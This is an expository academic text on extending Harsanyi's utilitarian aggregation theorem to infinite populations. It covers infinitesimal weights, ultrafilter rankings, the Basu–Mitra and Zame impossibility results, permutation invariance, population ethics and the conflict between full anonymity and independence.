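Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not assume anonymity, so it has the best chance of extending to infinite populations. Zhou (1997), in *Harsanyi's utilitarianism theorems*, proved that it does extend when everybody has a VNM utility. Social utility is then a linear function of individual utilities if and only if Pareto indifference holds. Under some regularity conditions, this function is an integral, the continuous counterpart of a weighted sum. Danan and colleagues extended their theorem on incomplete preferences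 to infinite populations, assuming finitely many outcomes. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* drops the assumptions of finitely many outcomes, completeness and continuity.

This works well for types. If a planner thinks Ann probably likes the library, the Ann who likes it should have more weight than the Ann who hates it, and nobody would want to swap the two. The weights then partly serve as probabilities.

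Suppose everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1, and social utility is a real number, 0 if everyone is at 0 and 1 if everyone is at 1. At most a thousand people can then have a weight of 1/1000 or more, since 1,001 such people would push the total above 1. By the same reasoning, all but finitely many people have a weight below one in a trillion. If the people are successive generations, distant generations are therefore heavily discounted. For example, a planner who halves the weight with each generation counts the eleventh generation 1/1024 as much as the first. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, quotes the economist Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928 that such discounting arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

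Weights can be positive and equal only if they are infinitesimal, and then society's ranking violates continuity. In an example from McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, society averages everyone's utilities using a probability distribution that gives each person the same infinitesimal probability ε. Raising a billion people from 0 to 1 adds a billion times ε, which is less than any positive real number. Society therefore prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of raising everybody from 0 to 1 over raising a billion people for certain. All the Pareto conditions hold, and each person's own ranking is complete and continuous.

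In the example, the weights of individuals do not determine the weights of infinite groups. One such distribution gives the even-numbered people together a probability of about ½. Another, built by counting two even-numbered people for every odd-numbered one, gives them about ⅔, with the same ε for each person. This is why the general theorem yields a linear map that need not be a sum. We can single out any finite number of people, such as Ann and Bob, and write social utility as the sum of their utilities plus a linear function of everyone else's. But when infinitely many people remain, that function does not come from adding up their utilities one by one. Under Pareto indifference alone, social utility can even give every individual zero weight. For example, if it depends only on the level that utilities approach in the distant future, no change that affects finitely many people makes any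 difference.

### Lists of gains that no lottery produces

The same example answers Zhou's open question of whether the theorem needs domain richness, the condition that for every conceivable list of gains, some pair of lotteries produces a multiple of that list. For a finite population with real-valued utilities, this is the same condition as Independent Prospects. The linear map in the theorem assigns a social value to every list of gains, including lists that no two lotteries could produce. Under semi-strong Pareto, this map should never give a negative value to a list in which nobody loses. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas can guarantee such a map for any scale we choose for social utility if they assume domain richness. Zhou had shown that the theorem does not need it under some further assumptions.

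In the example with infinitesimal weights, all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The gains 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on grow without limit, so the utility differences between two lotteries can never be a nonzero multiple of them.

1. Cut the list off at n, so that everyone from person n onward gains n. Dividing this by n gives a list of utilities between 0 and 1 in which all but finitely many people are at 1. Its average is infinitely close to 1, so the value of the cut-off list is at least n − 1.
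2. In the full list, nobody gains less than in the cut-off list, so its value must also be at least n − 1.
3. This holds for every n, so the value must be infinite. But the scale for social utility in the example has no infinite values.

The problem can arise without infinitesimals. Suppose the first generation has weight ½ and each later generation has half the weight of the one before. Gains of 2, 4, 8 and so on then each add 1 to the total, so the total is not finite. This matters little, because the map works on every list of gains that is a multiple of a difference between two lotteries, and fails only for gains that could never occur. A scale with enough infinite values would also solve the problem.

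### Swapping finitely many people

Pivato (2014), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, keeps finite anonymity and replaces lotteries and strong independence with separability, which keeps unaffected people from influencing a choice. Utilities belong to an ordered group, as in Pivato and Tchouante's theorem, so some may be infinitely larger than others. If society ranks two distributions exactly when they differ for only finitely many people, it satisfies finite anonymity and separability if and only if there is a single utility function u, used for everyone, such that x is at least as good as y exactly when

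Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Only finitely many terms are nonzero, so this is an ordinary sum. As with vector-valued utilities, leximin satisfies the formula. If enough copies of any improvement can outweigh any other change that affects finitely many people, u can take real values.

Most policies that affect the future make a difference to infinitely many people. To rank these policies, Pivato uses an ultrafilter, a rule that sorts all collections of finite groups of people into large and small ones. Exactly one of any collection and its complement is large, and the overlap of two large collections is large. One distribution is at least as good as another if its total is at least as high for every group in some large collection. This gives a complete ranking of distributions by a sum that may be infinite, and the ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and separability. The only additional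 axiom is a weak continuity condition. It says that society prefers x to y overall if, for every group in a large collection, it prefers giving the group's members what they get in x to giving them what they get in y, whatever everybody else gets.

Some rankings depend on the ultrafilter in ways that have no ethical justification. Compare giving 1 to all the odd-numbered people with giving 1 to all the even-numbered people. Among the first N people, the two totals are equal if N is even, and the odd-numbered people are one ahead if N is odd. The two distributions are therefore equally good if the groups with even N form a large collection, and the first is better if the groups with odd N do. If we instead use groups that contain two even-numbered people for every odd-numbered one, the second is better by an infinite amount.

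Adding more permutations to finite anonymity does not remove this arbitrariness. Suppose society is indifferent when every odd-numbered person swaps with the next person (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on). The two distributions are then equally good, and Pivato's ultrafilter can accommodate this. It seems just as reasonable to be indifferent when every even-numbered person swaps with the next (2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on). But doing the first set of swaps and then the second produces exactly the rearrangement that made person 1 better off at nobody's expense, so society can be indifferent to one set of swaps but not to both. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, finds that the largest sets of permutations that avoid such conflicts also involve ultrafilters.

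### No formula for a complete ranking

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function on infinite lists of utilities satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. In their short proof, they label the people with the rational numbers between 0 and 1 instead of whole numbers.

1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) give 1 to everyone whose label is below r and 0 to everyone else. Let y(r) be the same except that one more person gets 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) is better than x(r), so a real-valued function would leave an interval between their values.
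2. Take a larger number s. Infinitely many people have labels between r and s, so y(r) gives 1 to fewer people than x(s), apart perhaps from the one additional person, whom we can swap with somebody between r and s. By finite anonymity and strong Pareto, x(s) is better than y(r).
3. The intervals for different numbers therefore never overlap. Each contains a rational number, but there are more real numbers r than rational numbers, so this is impossible.

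*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) points out that this rules out only a numerical representation. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. One can start with a partial ranking that puts x above y when some rearrangement of finitely many entries makes x better than y by strong Pareto. By a lemma of Edward Szpilrajn, this partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary choices at once without a rule for making them.

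Zame proved that Svensson could not have avoided this. Suppose we draw each generation's utility at random between 0 and 1. For any ranking we could define by ordinary means, the probability that one random list is better than another should be well defined. Mathematicians call a ranking measurable if it has this property. Zame showed that no complete ranking with finite anonymity is measurable if it ranks x above y whenever everybody is better off under x.

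1. Rearranging finitely many entries never changes which of two lists is better. By a theorem in probability, an event that is unaffected by such rearrangements has probability 0 or 1. The first list is as likely to be better as the second, and they can't both be better, so each probability is 0. Two random lists are therefore almost certain to be equally good, and some list z is exactly as good as almost every other list.
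2. For each generation, pick a limit slightly below 1, with the limits approaching 1 so fast that more than half of all lists stay within them. Raise every entry in those lists by half the distance between its limit and 1. The raised lists also make up more than half of all lists.
3. Almost all the original lists are as good as z, and raising a list makes it better for everybody. The raised versions of these lists are therefore better than z, so none of them is among the originals. But two collections that each contain more than half of all lists must overlap.

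In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which the axioms behind almost all of classical analysis hold and every set of real numbers is measurable. So we can't prove from those axioms that the ranking exists, and Zame shows that even if it exists, nobody can explicitly describe it. Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion by another method.

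Zame also claims that any such ranking treats almost all pairs of lists as equally good. Greinecker and Nielsen refute this in a correction. They slightly modify Svensson's construction to obtain a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity but treats almost no two lists as equally good. Zame's results on measurability and description still stand, so someone who believes that the right ranking is complete must accept that no planner could write it down. This is a bigger problem for a guide to policy than for a theory of what is true.

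### Rearranging both options in the same way

Finite anonymity also permits rules that depend on the order in which we count people. The overtaking criterion, for example, prefers one distribution to another if its running total is higher from some point on. Depending on order may be tolerable for generations, but infinitely many people spread across space have no natural order. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, use a different condition. Permutation Invariance requires that if w is at least as good as v, and we rearrange both in the same way, the rearranged w must be at least as good as the rearranged v. Strong Pareto satisfies this condition without favouring anybody, which is a reason to regard Permutation Invariance as a form of impartiality even though it is weaker than full anonymity.

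Given strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance rules out completeness. Let w give 1 to the even-numbered people and 0 to everyone else, and let v give 1 to the odd-numbered people and 0 to everyone else. Swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on turns each distribution into the other, so if either were better than the other, the reverse would also hold. Suppose instead that they are equally good, and let w′ be w with person 2 lowered to 0. By strong Pareto, w′ is worse than w and therefore worse than v. But leaving person 2 in place and swapping 4 with 1, 6 with 3, and so on turns w′ and v into each other, so w′ would also have to be better than v. This is a contradiction, so w and v are unranked.

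Goodman and Lederman add Quasi-Independence, which says that if w is at least as good as v, it remains so when each person's utility in both is averaged with their utility in a third distribution. Among distributions that each contain only finitely many utility levels, if any ranking satisfying strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance and Quasi-Independence ranks w at least as good as v, then so does a particular ranking called the sum preorder. The sum preorder ranks w at least as good as v exactly when only finitely many people are worse off under w, and either infinitely many are better off or the gains add up to at least as much as the losses.

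If infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, the options are always unranked, however rare the losers and however small their losses. For example, v and w are unranked if everyone is at 1 under v, while under w one person in a million is at 0 and everyone else is at 101.

1. Rearranging v changes nothing, so if w is at least as good as v, so is every rearrangement of w.
2. Divide the people into 200 infinite groups. One rearrangement of w gives 101 to the first group and 0 to everyone else, another gives 101 to the second group, and so on.
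3. By Quasi-Independence, the average of these 200 rearrangements is at least as good as v. But it gives everyone 101/200, or about 0.5, which is worse than 1 for everybody.

Rearrangements that give 0 to one group at a time and 101 to the rest likewise show that v is not at least as good as w. Almost any policy with effects that never end will make infinitely many people better off and infinitely many worse off, so this ranking would be of little use for choosing among such policies.

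The theorem covers only distributions with finitely many levels, and Goodman and Lederman show that this restriction matters. Suppose one option gives 1 to every even-numbered person, while another gives 1 to the first odd-numbered person, ½ to the second, ⅓ to the third, and so on. The sum preorder does not rank the two, but a larger ranking that satisfies all three conditions puts the first option higher.

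### Finitely many people at a time

All these difficulties require distributions in which infinitely many people exist. We can avoid them by allowing infinitely many possible people but only finitely many who might exist under any given lottery. Any rearrangement of an outcome then has the same effect as one that moves finitely many people, so finite anonymity is as strong as full anonymity. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* covers this setting by treating nonexistence, written Ω, as a welfare state.

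To compare two lotteries, we take a finite group that includes everybody who might exist under either, average its members' prospects under each lottery, and rank the two averages by the individual preorder. The ranking must not depend on which group we choose. If only Ann exists, at level 8, a group of two gives an average prospect with a ½ chance of 8 and a ½ chance of nonexistence, Ω. A group of five lowers the chance of 8 to ⅕. Enlarging the group always mixes both average prospects with the same share of Ω, so the ranking is consistent only if such mixing never changes the order. This condition, Omega Independence, requires that P is at least as good as Q exactly when any mixture of P with Ω, in rational proportions, is at least as good as the same mixture of Q with Ω.

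Omega Independence is strong independence restricted to mixtures with nonexistence. The individual preorder can satisfy it and still violate every axiom of expected utility theory. The condition is also neutral between the main views about how many people there should be:

- The total view gives nonexistence a utility of 0 and ranks prospects by expected utility.
- A critical-level view does the same but gives nonexistence a positive utility, such as 2, so that adding a person improves the outcome only if their life is above that level.
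- The average view ranks prospects by expected utility given that the person exists. Mixing a prospect with nonexistence leaves this figure unchanged.

| Population | Total view | Critical level of 2 | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Two people at 6 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Five people at 3 | 15 | 5 | 3 |

Under each view, a different population is better. The theorem doesn't settle which view is right because they differ only about the individual preorder, which is an input to the theorem. A theorist who thinks that no life can be better or worse than nonexistence can leave life and nonexistence unranked. In that case, if the individual preorder satisfies strong independence, the social preorder cannot rank adding Bob against leaving him out when nobody else is affected.

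Full strong independence rules out the average view, on which existing at 8 for certain is exactly as good as a ½ chance of existing at 8 and otherwise not existing. If we mix each option half and half with existing at 0, the first is worth 4 but the second only 2.67, because it now has a ¼ chance of 8, a ½ chance of 0 and a ¼ chance of nonexistence. The average view also behaves oddly under risk. A coin toss between one person at 8 and five people at 3 is valued at the expected total, 11.5, divided by the expected population, 3, or about 3.83, although the two possible averages are 8 and 3. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* also covers changing populations, and its dominance conditions lead to a family of total views.

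Requiring the number of possible people to be finite excludes some ordinary cases as well as infinite worlds. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of dying out in each century. Then, with probability 1, only finitely many people will ever live. But every century has some chance of being populated, so a single lottery gives each of infinitely many possible people some chance of existing, and the theorem does not apply.

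### Keeping full anonymity

The remaining option is to keep full anonymity, which requires weakening Pareto drastically. Any two distributions that give 1 to infinitely many people and 0 to infinitely many others are rearrangements of each other, so a world in which one person in a million is at 1 is as good as a world in which all but one in a million are at 1.

Whether society can at least prefer changes that make everybody better off depends on which utility levels are possible. Suppose infinitely many people are at the levels …, ⅕, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ⅘, …, one at each, with no lowest or highest level. If each person moves up to the next level, everybody gains, but the new distribution is a rearrangement of the old one. Full anonymity therefore conflicts even with this mildest form of Pareto if the possible levels include a chain that is endless in both directions.

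Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, find that such chains are the only obstacle. When the possible levels contain no such chain, they construct a real-valued function that no permutation changes and that satisfies a Pareto condition for improvements that reach almost everyone. With only finitely many levels, for example, a simple rule ranks distributions by the lowest level that infinitely many people have, which rises whenever all but finitely many people gain. An intermediate condition by Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, applies when the share of generations that gain approaches 100%. Together with anonymity, it permits a real-valued, explicitly described ranking only if there are finitely many levels. Ordinary scales, on which utility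 can take any value in an interval, meet neither requirement.

These results cover only distributions without risk, and adding Harsanyi's lotteries makes full anonymity untenable. By full anonymity, giving 1 to the even-numbered people and 0 to everyone else is as good as giving 1 to the odd-numbered people and 0 to everyone else. By strong independence, a coin toss between the two is as good as either. The coin toss gives each person a ½ chance of 1 and a ½ chance of 0. Anteriority requires indifference between lotteries that give everybody the same prospects, so the coin toss is as good as a lottery with a ½ chance that everyone gets 1 and a ½ chance that everyone gets 0.

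Now divide the people into four infinite groups and give 1 to everyone in one group, chosen at random. By the same reasoning, this is exactly as good as giving 1 to the even-numbered people, and also as a ¼ chance that everyone gets 1. A ½ chance that everyone gets 1 is therefore exactly as good as a ¼ chance. Strong independence then implies that everyone at 1 is exactly as good as everyone at 0. Weakening Pareto further cannot avoid this conclusion, because the argument uses no Pareto condition stronger than Anteriority. Anyone who wants full anonymity in an infinite population must reject either strong independence for society or Anteriority.
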